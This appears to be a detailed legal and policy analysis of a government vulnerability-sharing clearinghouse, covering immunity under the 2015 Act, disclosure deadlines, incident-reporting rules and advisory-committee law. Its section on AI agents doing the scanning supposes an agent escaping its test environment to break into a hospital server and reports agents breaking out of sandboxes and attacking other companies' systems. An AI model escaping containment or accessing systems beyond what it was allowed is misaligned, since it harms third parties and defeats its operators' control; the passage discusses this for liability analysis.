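That proof often comes from the company's own files. *When Your Vendor's Breach Becomes Your Lawsuit*, an article on bank litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes how a bank's contracts, supplier reviews, monitoring records and incident logs become exhibits in class actions. Plaintiffs use these records, including those the bank keeps to satisfy its regulator, to argue that the bank knew or should have known about a supplier's weaknesses and didn't respond.

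An alert can also create legal risk for the company that receives it. New York's Department of Financial Services warned banks about a flaw in IT software and then acknowledged that some companies it oversees were affected (Pape, 2026, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*). A bank that got the warning and did nothing would have trouble claiming it didn't know about the flaw.

Gold Eagle's alerts, which could be numerous, would create the same difficulty. The Act's immunity for receiving an alert wouldn't protect a company from a customer who sues over an unpatched system, because the suit would be about what the company did after receiving the alert. Refusing alerts also carries legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have signed up.

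### A hypothetical: the breached bank

In a hypothetical case, a bank reports a flaw to CISA through VINCE-NT on 1 October 2026. The flaw is in an open-source library that the bank uses for its customer website, and no patch exists. The library's maintainers publish one on 15 October. The bank plans to install it during scheduled maintenance in November, but on 31 October attackers use the flaw to copy the records of 200,000 customers.

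| Who complains | Allegation | Position under the 2015 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that sells the library | The report damaged its business | The bank has immunity |
| Customers | The report helped attackers find the flaw | The bank has immunity |
| Customers | The bank left the flaw open | No immunity |
| The bank's regulator | The bank patches too slowly | The regulator can't use the submission but can use the bank's own records |
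| Shareholders | The bank misdescribed its security | No immunity |

The bank's main problem is the customers' claim that it left the flaw open. Before 15 October it had no patch to install, but it could have switched off the affected feature, restricted access to it, or watched for attacks. The report shows it knew enough to do so. For the period after 15 October, the two sides would dispute whether the bank needed more than 16 days to test and install the patch. The federal deadlines of 3 to 60 days don't bind the bank, but both sides could cite them.

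The bank would probably not have been much safer if it had kept quiet. The customers' lawyers could still demand its scan results, emails and repair tickets, which would show that it knew about the flaw on the same date. Reporting the flaw adds a clear, dated record held by someone else, but it also helps the bank's defence, because the bank told the people who could write a patch and they wrote one. A bank that found the flaw, told nobody and left it open would look worse to a jury.

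The wording of the report can still help the plaintiffs, for example if an engineer calls a flaw "trivial to exploit" to get an analyst's attention. Engineers should describe the flaw accurately and leave out opinions about the bank's defences.

A bank must tell its regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). Once notified, the examiner has a reason to ask for the bank's files that is unrelated to the submission.

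Steptoe advises companies to record how they checked, ranked, fixed and tested each flaw, and to keep their communications with federal agencies ready for an audit. It also recommends keeping risk acceptance memos, which explain why a manager decided to leave a flaw unfixed for a time. Such a memo would help the bank if it explained that installing the patch early could have stopped payments, and listed the precautions in place until November. If it said only that the bank was busy, the customers could use it as evidence against the bank.

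The bank might want to recover its losses from whoever supplied the faulty software. It usually can't if the code is open source, because the licences disclaim liability, but commercial suppliers are more exposed. *Credit union sues TruStage over cybersecurity incident* (Pape, 2026) describes a class action against TruStage, a supplier to credit unions, as an early test of whether credit unions can hold suppliers liable for failing to provide the security they promise. If such suits succeed, software makers will have another reason to care about when they first learned of a flaw.

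### SolarWinds and candid internal records

The shareholders' complaint in this example resembles the case brought against the software company SolarWinds by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors. In 2020, hackers widely believed to work for Russia put malicious code into updates of the company's Orion software. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had overstated the company's security in public and played down risks they knew about.

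Brown had raised those risks himself, writing in a 2018 presentation to colleagues that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, thirty current and former security chiefs filed a brief against the SEC's use of such assessments. They warned that this use would "chill internal discussions" and discourage companies from working with the government.

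In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He held that the law on internal accounting controls concerns financial accounting, and he declined to judge the company's post-attack statements in hindsight. He let the SEC pursue its claims about a security statement on the company's website, which described its password and access controls.

According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025), the SEC later conceded that SolarWinds had carried out several of the practices described there. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

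So the outcome gives other companies limited reassurance. Engelmayer is a trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow his ruling. Tannenbaum and Rudawski note that state regulators and private plaintiffs can still sue. Since December 2023, SEC rules have also required public companies to report material cyber incidents and describe how they manage cyber risk, which gives shareholders more public statements to compare with a company's internal records.

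SolarWinds is also an imperfect precedent for Gold Eagle, because the SEC's complaint concerned the company's statements to the public and investors, not a vulnerability report to the government. Companies should still check that their public statements agree with their reports. For example, if a bank promises on its website to fix critical flaws within a week, but reports one to CISA that it has known about for three months, it should correct the website.

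### Contracts that forbid sharing

A company that finds a vulnerability may have agreed by contract not to disclose it. Security firms usually sign nondisclosure agreements before they test a client's software, and some software licences restrict what customers may disclose about a product.

The 2015 Act overrides conflicting laws, but under Section 1507 it does not "amend, repeal, or supersede" current or future contracts or terms of service. Section 1507 also preserves trade secret and intellectual property rights, which could matter if a submission includes someone else's code.

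This is hard to reconcile with the immunity clause, which bars any "cause of action" for sharing in accordance with the Act. If a client sued a security firm for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, the firm could argue that those words cover contract claims too. The client would answer that making a contract unenforceable in effect supersedes it. The client probably has the better argument, particularly if it gave the firm the information, because the Act requires recipients to respect lawful restrictions on what they receive. The firm could also lose the client even if it won in court.

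Standard exceptions in these agreements may not cover reports to Gold Eagle. Many allow disclosures that the law requires, but reporting is voluntary. Some allow disclosures to government agencies, which is one reason K&L Gates advises considering how nondisclosure terms apply to a university-run platform. A report to CISA through VINCE-NT would fit that exception better than a report to SEI.

The simplest solution is to ask for consent or let the software's maker submit the report. In new contracts, a company can include a clause that lets it report vulnerabilities to CISA and to whoever maintains the affected code. A supplier may reasonably ask for advance notice in return.

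### The finder and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation in various circumstances. Someone who runs an AI model over public source code on their own machine faces little risk under it. The main risk comes from testing a flaw on someone else's live system. The finder's report could then become evidence, because the 2015 Act lets the government use submissions to investigate computer fraud.

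The main protection is a Justice Department policy from 19 May 2022, set out in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. The department tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

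The policy also rules out charges based solely on breaking a public website's terms of service. But if the owner sends a clear demand to stop, the department will treat any later access as unauthorised. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges.

The policy was still in effect when K&L Gates discussed it in late July 2026. The firm described it as "a different and more fragile footing" than the protections for companies that share information. According to the manual, the policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A later administration could withdraw it, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a finder who relies on the policy today could still be charged after it is withdrawn.

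The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) only instructs federal prosecutors, so it doesn't bind civil plaintiffs. Congress separately gave victims of some violations the right to sue, and the department can't take that right away. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* makes the same point about civil claims. States also have their own computer crime laws and prosecutors, who don't answer to the Justice Department.

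Permission from the owner protects a finder much better, because it weakens federal, state and civil claims. Many companies publish disclosure policies that let outsiders test certain systems by certain methods. A finder should save a copy of the policy before testing and stay within its limits.

### When an AI agent does the scanning

The Justice Department's policy doesn't mention AI agents, so prosecutors would have to work out how it applies to them. Prosecutors would charge the person or company running the agent, and the policy requires them to be able to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

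Suppose an engineer tells an agent to test a library in an isolated environment, but the agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's server. A criminal charge against the engineer looks weak if they didn't know, but much stronger if they saw the agent enter the server and let it continue. The charge would look stronger still if the engineer had told the agent to try a flaw in the library on any live system it could find.

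The policy treats technical barriers, such as a login screen, as possible evidence that a person knew to stay out. But an agent could get past a barrier in seconds and record this in a log that nobody reads until the next day. Under the policy's wording, an unread log shouldn't be enough to prove that the engineer knew about the barrier at the time, though a prosecutor might argue that the engineer deliberately avoided reading it.

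The engineer might also fail the test for good-faith research, which requires the work to be "designed to avoid any harm". That is difficult to say of an agent with unrestricted internet access and no supervision. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its agents had already broken out of their test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems.

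Those incidents matter most in civil court, where the hospital could sue for negligence and argue that, by the autumn of 2026, anyone running such an agent should have known it might escape. The 2015 Act's immunity wouldn't help, because the suit would be over the break-in, not the report that followed. The best precautions are to limit the agent's connections to a list of approved targets and to require a person's approval before it touches a live system.

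### The case for wider immunity

Shane Barney, the former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that amendments should add "data protection layers" to better protect companies that report their own flaws, so that trying to do the right thing doesn't expose them to other legal consequences. He cited SolarWinds as an example of the risks companies face when deciding whether to share sensitive information.

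Barney is right that the 2015 Act protects the breached bank from liability for sending its report but doesn't stop customers from using the bank's copy to prove what it knew. A company's lawyers may reasonably hesitate to create that evidence for a programme that hasn't published its terms.

However, broad immunity would weaken the incentive to patch, because fear of a lawsuit is one reason companies spend money on fixing flaws. If reporting a flaw protected a company from all later liability, it could file a report and leave the flaw unpatched for months, while its customers bore the losses from any breach. Barney acknowledged that incentives sometimes require "the carrot and the stick, not just the carrot".

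Congress could instead keep the report itself out of civil cases, much as the PCII programme does for the submissions it accepts. This wouldn't reduce the incentive to patch, because the company would remain liable for its delay. But it would do little to protect the breached bank, because the bank's scan results and repair tickets would prove the same thing.

To reassure that bank, Congress would have to excuse some of the delay itself. It could give immunity for a limited period to companies that report promptly, take precautions while they wait and install the patch by a deadline. That seems better than blanket immunity, though lawmakers would have to choose a deadline that works for both a bank's website and a hospital's equipment.

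## When a vulnerability may be disclosed, and to whom

Gold Eagle has no published rule on when participants may disclose a flaw. As far as is publicly known, officials haven't answered the questions Mayer Brown raised in July about how long findings stay among participants, what is made public afterwards, and whether a software maker may tell its customers. The best available guide is the policy CERT/CC applies to its own cases, because Gold Eagle was built to feed VINCE and, according to Jamison, CISA said in August that its disclosure programme would keep its established standards.

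### The 45-day default

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on a security mailing list, and it took effect on 9 October that year.

Setting a date for publishing a flaw, even if it is still unpatched, gives researchers a reason to wait. CERT/CC has found that those who see no prospect of responsible disclosure often publish flaws themselves to force the maker to act. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doesn't think a shorter period would help. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It tells makers its publication plans and will negotiate the date.

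CERT/CC sends the report to the affected makers as soon as it practically can. During those 45 days, it may also tell anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, including makers of similar products, outside experts, its sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. CISA sponsors VINCE and the Department of War sponsors SEI, so both could learn of a flaw before the public does.

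Everyone CERT/CC adds to a case can read the finder's original report, according to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*. A bank that reports a vulnerability should therefore not name its own systems that run the software. The bank can edit the report only until CERT/CC accepts or declines it.

Finders who want to stay anonymous can open a VINCE account with a pseudonym and a disposable email address and still take part in the discussion. A finder who reports without an account can't see the case or argue about the publication date in VINCE.

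A maker can't block publication by ignoring CERT/CC or refusing to fix the flaw. CERT/CC will keep trying to reach an unresponsive maker but can publish without it. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* asks makers to mark a product as "affected" even if they no longer support it or have decided not to fix it. By default, only the coordinators see the maker's statement before publication, and the public sees it afterwards. CERT/CC may add its own comment if it disagrees.

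CISA's August statement suggests that Gold Eagle hasn't changed these rules for reports that become cases. But Gold Eagle may screen a report before it becomes a case, and it's unclear whether the screening time counts towards the 45 days. Reports that never become cases and flaws that Gold Eagle finds in its own search have no known publication date.

CISA's move to VINCE-NT further complicates disclosure, because CERT/CC's policy doesn't automatically apply to cases that CISA manages. CISA has long reserved the right to publish a vulnerability 45 days after first contacting the maker, if the maker doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable. CISA's rule is easier on cooperative makers than CERT/CC's. A company that reports through VINCE-NT should ask which rule its coordinator will follow.

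### The shortage of analysts

CERT/CC's policy says the 45 days start with the initial report, but its advice on working with CERT/CC says they start when it first tries to contact the maker. The difference is small if an analyst forwards the report the next day, but it could grow to weeks or months if reports wait that long for an analyst, as Katie Moussouris warns they could.

Suppose a report sits for 30 days before anyone contacts the software's maker. If the 45-day disclosure period starts with the report, the maker has only 15 days left to write a patch. If it starts with the first contact, the maker gets all 45 days, but the public doesn't learn of the flaw until day 75, and attackers may find it before then. CERT/CC can negotiate a compromise, though that also takes an analyst's time.

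CERT/CC can also decline a case, depending on how serious and widespread the flaw is and how much CERT/CC can contribute. If it does, it advises the finder to work directly with the maker, so a finder who waited a month for that answer before contacting the maker has lost that time.

The volume of AI findings makes it harder for maintainers to patch bugs before CERT/CC's default 45-day disclosure deadline. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, reported that Anthropic had sent maintainers formal reports of 530 serious bugs found by Mythos. Maintainers had patched 75 of them by 22 May, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. If all 530 had gone through CERT/CC and reached their 45th day by then, the default would have made 455 unpatched flaws public.

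CERT/CC would almost certainly have used its discretion to delay most of them. But a deadline that coordinators routinely extend gives makers less reason to hurry, and someone has to decide on each extension.

Gold Eagle could instead send a maintainer the most serious reports first and start each report's 45-day period when it arrives. Volunteers would get a manageable queue, but the government would be holding flaws it hadn't yet reported to anyone who could fix them. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle should start smaller, because one organisation can handle far less than all the country's critical software.

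### Warning customers first

The closest thing to an official answer on whether a maker may warn its customers first is the July guidance from CISA, the NSA and their foreign partners, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It counts customer notifications as public disclosure, along with blog posts and the CVE record, and advises makers to agree on the timing with the finder or coordinator. A maker that follows this advice wouldn't warn its customers first without that agreement.

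Some open-source projects have stricter rules. *Embargo Policy* is a template from the security group of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF TAG Security), which supports open-source cloud software. It forbids people on a project's security list from disclosing a flaw, or even hinting at it, before the agreed date unless the list approves. Anyone who leaks information must report what they leaked and to whom.

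The argument against telling customers about a flaw is that any of them could leak it. CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to fail, which is a problem for a clearinghouse that wants to reach whole industries. But a hospital or power company may need time to prepare for a patch, or to disconnect a machine it can't patch.

CERT/CC's practice of telling at-risk infrastructure sites early is a reasonable compromise. A maker could ask the coordinator to approve a similar warning to certain customers, with a workaround and as little detail about the flaw as possible. The situation is harder for a maker whose contracts already oblige it to tell customers promptly about known flaws, and it should change those contracts to allow a delay during coordinated disclosure. Steptoe also advises companies to draft their public statements in advance and to account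 for the order in which the government wants people to be told.

Keeping a flaw quiet for too long is also dangerous. CISA and its partners point out that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the flaw independently. This argument is stronger now that attackers can use AI to search the same code. The agencies also oppose "silent fixes", in which a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know it matters.

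The agencies advise makers to avoid blanket nondisclosure agreements, and to check that any outside coordinator they use doesn't use one to prohibit disclosure. They make an exception for software built for government use, where they recommend non-public disclosure. If the Treasury required Gold Eagle participants to keep findings secret indefinitely, it would be imposing a term that CISA itself tells companies to avoid. An embargo with an end date would be consistent with the guidance.

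They also list what a good advisory contains: the affected versions, the cause, the severity, any signs of exploitation, the fix or workaround, and the CVE number. Customers should be able to read it without logging in. The list doesn't include working exploit code, so a company that gives Gold Eagle an exploit has good grounds to ask officials to keep it out of the advisory.

### Several deadlines for one flaw

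CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* puts the normal period before publication at 45 to 90 days and recommends treating any stated period as a starting point for negotiation. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* normally gives makers 120 days but rules out extensions. Another firm, Trail of Bits, gives makers 90 days to release a patch under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. If they meet that deadline, it publishes the details 30 days after the patch.

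Suppose three finders independently discover the same flaw in an open-source library and report it on different days.

| Finder | Date of report | Period | Deadline if no patch appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher using VulnCheck's rules | 1 October | 120 days | 29 January |
| A firm using Trail of Bits' rules | 20 October | 90 days | 18 January |
| A bank reporting through CERT/CC | 10 November | 45 days | 25 December |

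The bank's deadline comes first even though the bank was the last to report. Unless CERT/CC learns of the other reports and agrees to wait, the maintainers will have over three weeks less than the second finder would have given them.

Even if a patch comes early, VulnCheck and Trail of Bits have different disclosure dates. If the maintainers release a patch on 5 December, VulnCheck treats the flaw as public that day, while Trail of Bits withholds the details until 4 January. The extra month protects users less than it used to, because an attacker can use AI to compare the old and new code and work out what changed before users update. If attackers start using the flaw before any patch appears, VulnCheck shortens its deadline to seven days.

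When several people find the same flaw, the least patient one usually sets the disclosure date, because an embargo binds only the people who accepted it. Gold Eagle could help by recognising when reports describe the same flaw and asking everyone to agree on a date. This might be among its most useful services, but Gold Eagle can't make outsiders keep to that date.

A bug bounty also binds the finder to a contract. Some programmes forbid the finder to publish without the company's permission, and VulnCheck refuses to take part in those. CERT/CC tells finders to consider the legal effect of a nondisclosure agreement before they report. A researcher who accepts such terms and then reports the flaw to Gold Eagle could lose the reward or face a claim for breach of contract. Companies can prevent this by stating in their bounty rules that finders may also report to CISA.

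The three new industry schemes could also conflict with Gold Eagle, and Luta Security expects Gold Eagle to overlap with all of them. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is the most obvious problem, because the two coordinators could give the same maintainer different disclosure dates. Chainguard's Athena may hold another copy of a report that needs the same embargo. If customers of Lightwell, the IBM and Red Hat scheme, receive a fix before the vulnerability is published, any of them could identify the flaw by studying the fix.

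In August it was still unclear how the government's programme would fit with these schemes. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that each flaw would need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". A sensible flowchart would start with the maker, since usually only the maker can write the official patch. The finder would agree a disclosure date with the maker, then give CISA and any industry scheme that date and a list of who already knows. One coordinator would have the authority to change the date.

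### Notices that the law requires

Reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle is voluntary, but other laws require companies to report certain events within hours or days. Most of these rules cover only incidents that have already affected a computer system. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* distinguishes such incidents from vulnerability reports.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Effect of a Gold Eagle report |
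| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A public company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors | Four business days | Doesn't trigger it |
| Federal bank notification rule | A bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours | Doesn't trigger it |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | A covered operator has a substantial incident or pays a ransom | 72 hours for the incident, 24 for the payment, once the final rule is in force | Doesn't trigger it |
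| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security | 24 hours for an early warning, then fuller reports | Can trigger it, if the maker learns of the exploitation from the report |

A Gold Eagle report doesn't satisfy any of these duties. It goes to different recipients or contains different information.

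The three American rules could still apply while a company is studying a flaw. Suppose a bank finds a flaw in its payment software, reports it to CISA, and then discovers from its logs that someone used it in August to copy customer records. That discovery might trigger a duty under the rules, even though the vulnerability report did not. The bank would then have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to notify its regulator and, if it is a public company, whether it was material to investors.

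An embargo doesn't extend these deadlines, but a company can often meet them without revealing the flaw. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, a company doesn't have to publish technical details that would impede its response to the incident. It can delay the filing only if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The bank rule also requires service providers to tell affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts their services for four hours or more. A provider could report the outage and keep the cause confidential.

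The 2022 infrastructure law is the easiest to confuse with Gold Eagle, because CISA receives the reports under both. But an incident report has to describe what happened to the operator, so describing a flaw in a software library wouldn't be enough. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The reporting duties begin only once the final rule is in force, so an operator should check whether it is.

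The European rule differs in that a flaw alone can trigger it, if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes this duty, with a start date of 11 September 2026, on makers that sell software or connected devices in the EU, including American makers. After the early warning, the maker must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Policy Pulse* wrote in June that ENISA's reporting platform would launch without an automated connection, so staff would have to enter each report by hand.

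If a coordinator gives an American maker reliable evidence at nine on Monday morning that criminals are using a flaw in its product, the maker's early warning is due by nine on Tuesday morning, even if Gold Eagle wants the flaw kept secret until the following month. A researcher's working exploit wouldn't trigger this deadline, because the Act requires evidence that an attacker has used the flaw on someone's system without permission.

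The Act also partly settles the question about customers. A maker that knows attackers are exploiting a flaw must inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. A Gold Eagle agreement that prohibited this would force the maker to break either the agreement or European law, so any confidentiality clause should allow disclosures that the law requires. In exceptional circumstances, the European response team that receives a notice can delay passing it to its counterparts, including when the flaw is going through coordinated disclosure.

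### Whether agencies could keep a flaw secret

The NSA, which has a consulting role in Gold Eagle, might want some flaws left unpatched so that it can use them against foreign systems. The analyses by Mayer Brown, Steptoe and Wiley Rein don't discuss this possibility. The government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The National Security Council oversees it, according to a Defense Daily report on an update to the process.

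Under the 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a board of agencies that includes the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Department of War and the CIA. The NSA serves as secretariat. The board weighs the value of using the flaw for intelligence or law enforcement against the harm it could do if others found it. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the board can decide to keep a flaw secret.

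An ordinary report to CISA shouldn't go before this board, because the charter excludes flaws that come from security researchers and that officials intend to disclose quickly. While the 2015 Act is in force, it also limits how the government may use a submission, and breaking into a foreign ministry's network doesn't fit the permitted uses well. An agency might still argue that it needed the flaw to stop a specific threat of death or serious harm.

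Flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself have weaker protection. The Act's limits don't apply to them, because no company submitted them, and the maker may not know they exist. They seem to be the kind of flaw the board was set up to consider. Officials could reassure software makers by promising to report everything Gold Eagle finds, or by publishing how many flaws they withhold.

A simpler remedy for a company worried about its own findings is to tell the maker and CISA at the same time. The government then can't keep the flaw from the people who would fix it.

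## How companies can influence the terms

By early December 2026, officials had apparently not published terms for Gold Eagle or changed how it works in response to industry. CISA released its fact sheet in August and opened VINCE-NT in September, but no one has publicly attributed either step to company pressure. Companies can therefore still ask for a limit on embargoes or a promise about regulators before officials set the terms.

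### What the law firms advised

Four law firms gave companies different advice about what to do in the meantime. K&L Gates suggested that companies consider talking now to people they already know at the Treasury, CISA or the Department of War. The firm thought this made most sense for infrastructure operators and banks, and expected the Treasury to approach banks early. Mayer Brown suggested that companies look for chances to take part "to the extent it would help them reduce cyber risk".

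Charfoos and colleagues, of the law firm Paul Hastings, were more cautious, telling companies to work out, before sharing anything, which contractual or confidentiality safeguards they need. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by lawyers at Wiley Rein, recommended layers of protection, starting with the 2015 Act and adding a participation contract or government policy if the Act expires or doesn't clearly apply.

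A company can talk to officials without submitting a flaw, so this advice conflicts less than it seems to. A bank, for example, could ask its Treasury contact for written confidentiality terms and withhold its findings until it receives them. Mayer Brown's test is the hardest to apply, because nobody outside the programme can yet tell how much Gold Eagle reduces risk.

Law firms also write these alerts to win clients. Charfoos and colleagues close by inviting readers to contact the firm, and Wiley Rein's lawyers tell companies to consult counsel about the Act and their own sharing policies. None of the four firms tells any company that it can ignore Gold Eagle, though ignoring it may be sensible for a small software maker that rarely finds flaws in other people's code.

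### Agreements, guidance and legislation

A company with enough bargaining power could negotiate its own participation agreement, which could set an end date for embargoes, restrict who reads working exploits, and let a software maker warn its customers. The government has most reason to bargain with companies whose findings it wants, such as large banks and AI developers. Anthropic gave up some of its bargaining power in June by publicly promising to take part before anyone had seen the terms.

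An agreement can promise confidentiality, but it can't make a company immune from lawsuits. If a leaked report leads to an attack on a hospital, the patients can still sue the company that sent the report. The company might ask the Treasury to cover its losses instead, but it would probably fail because federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

Guidance from the Treasury or CISA would reach every participant, including those too small to negotiate. A single page of guidance could establish that CISA receives all Gold Eagle submissions through its designated process, which would remove most of the doubt about immunity while the 2015 Act is in force. Officials could also add an assurance of confidentiality and a box for marking a report as proprietary to the submission form. K&L Gates expected more detail to come through binding operational directives, but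 those wouldn't give companies any rights.

Outsiders may get a formal chance to comment on the submission form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions usually has to publish its plan and invite comments twice, first for 60 days and then for 30. CISA sought approval under the Act for the VINCE form. If Gold Eagle's form goes through the same process, even a volunteer maintainer with no contacts in Washington could object to a question or ask for a confidentiality notice.

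Only Congress can give companies new immunity from lawsuits under federal and state law. Besides renewing the 2015 Act, it could extend the Act's immunity to reports sent to the Treasury, or pay for more analysts. But companies that ask Congress for protection may also attract proposals they dislike. In Luta Security's post, Katie Moussouris urged governments to consider liability laws for commercial software makers. She also wanted governments to fund open-source maintainers and to make companies that sell closed-source software spend a share of their profits on the open-source libraries they use.

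### The rules on collective advice

Companies might have more influence if they advised the government together, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 restricts how officials can seek such advice. The act applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to get recommendations and the group includes people from outside the federal government. The agency then has to file a charter, balance the membership, announce meetings in advance, generally hold them in public, and make the group's records available.

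The law doesn't stop one bank from telling the Treasury what it wants. Government-wide rules also exempt meetings in which officials ask each person for individual advice, or in which the two sides only exchange facts. Trade associations can write joint letters. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department consulted about candidates for judgeships. The law would become a problem if the Treasury regularly brought banks and AI developers together to agree on recommended terms for Gold Eagle.

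Infrastructure companies used to have a way around this problem. The Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 and used its power under the Homeland Security Act to exempt it from the 1972 law. Companies in each sector, such as energy or water, ran their own councils and met officials privately. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. An American Public Power Association official later told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open dialogue, CyberScoop reported. However, the exemption only lifted the rules on advisory committees and gave nobody immunity from lawsuits.

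FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that industry and government then had no formal framework for this work for more than a year. The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026, only about two weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. The companies that helped build the clearinghouse therefore probably did most of that work without a council to protect joint advice. That wouldn't have broken the law if they wrote software or gave their views separately.

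ANCHOR-CI is also exempt from the 1972 law. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) contains the same exemption, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents it as a key difference from CIPAC. The new framework has councils for sectors, industries, regions and cross-sector problems. A cross-sector council seems the best place to discuss Gold Eagle, because CyberScoop describes those councils as a forum for emerging threats, including previously unknown vulnerabilities. The industry councils could give AI developers and cloud companies a place they lacked under the old system.

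The exemption may not cover advice to the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle. Congress authorized the Secretary of Homeland Security to grant the exemption, and the councils advise that Secretary through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), a summary of the founding notice. If a council sent joint recommendations straight to the Treasury, a critic could argue that the Treasury was using an advisory committee without following the rules. The council would do better to advise CISA, which could then raise the matter with the Treasury.

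Documents may still become public even when meetings are private. A commentary in CyberScoop points out that exempting a council from the 1972 law doesn't exempt its records from FOIA. The 2015 Act wouldn't do much to protect a company's proposal for a shorter embargo, because the proposal doesn't describe a threat or a vulnerability. Companies should therefore write such proposals assuming that competitors may read them.

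It's also unclear how much say companies will have in the new councils. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, explains in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that CISA must now approve the councils, their leaders and their members, whereas the old sector councils largely governed themselves. The founding notice left many detailed procedures to future bylaws. In September, CISA was still setting up the structure, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

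### Draft terms from an earlier programme

SEI has already drafted terms for a voluntary vulnerability programme. *DIB-VDP Feasibility Study* (Yarbrough and Tyzenhaus, 2020) proposed a one-year pilot in which outside researchers would look for flaws in the systems of 20 defence contractors and report them to the Department of Defense, which would pass each report to the affected company. The study includes a sample agreement for the companies to sign. The department later ran such a pilot, and its final terms may have differed from this draft.

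The draft answers several of the questions that Gold Eagle's organisers have left open.

| Question about Gold Eagle | What the SEI draft provides | How well it would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does joining affect a company's standing with the government? | Joining or staying out doesn't by itself change a cybersecurity rating, and participation isn't meant to help or hurt a bid for defence contracts | Well for defence suppliers; bank regulators would have to make their own promise |
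| Does a vulnerability report count as a cyber incident? | No, but the company must still report any incident it discovers while fixing the flaw | Well |
| Who can read a company's information? | Government staff and contractors with confidentiality duties, and others who need it for national security or where the law requires | Partly, because the exceptions are broad |
| What happens if someone files a FOIA request? | The government claims any exemption that applies and tells the company, which can object | Well |
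| Will officials name the participants? | Only if the company consents, apart from listing its systems for researchers | Well |
| Must participants fix flaws by a deadline? | They must make reasonable, good-faith efforts to meet a timeline based on severity, and officials can remove those that miss it | Poorly for volunteers and for equipment that is hard to patch |
| Can a participant sue a finder? | Not if officials decide that the finder acted in good faith and followed the rules, even after the participant leaves | Well, but only against companies that sign |
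| Can officials change the terms? | Yes, but the company can first choose to accept the new terms or leave | Well |
| How does a company leave? | By written notice at any time, with activities ending within ten business days | Partly, because the company can't take its information back |

The promise not to sue finders would be especially useful, because the Justice Department's policy leaves them open to private lawsuits. Companies outside the programme could still sue them.

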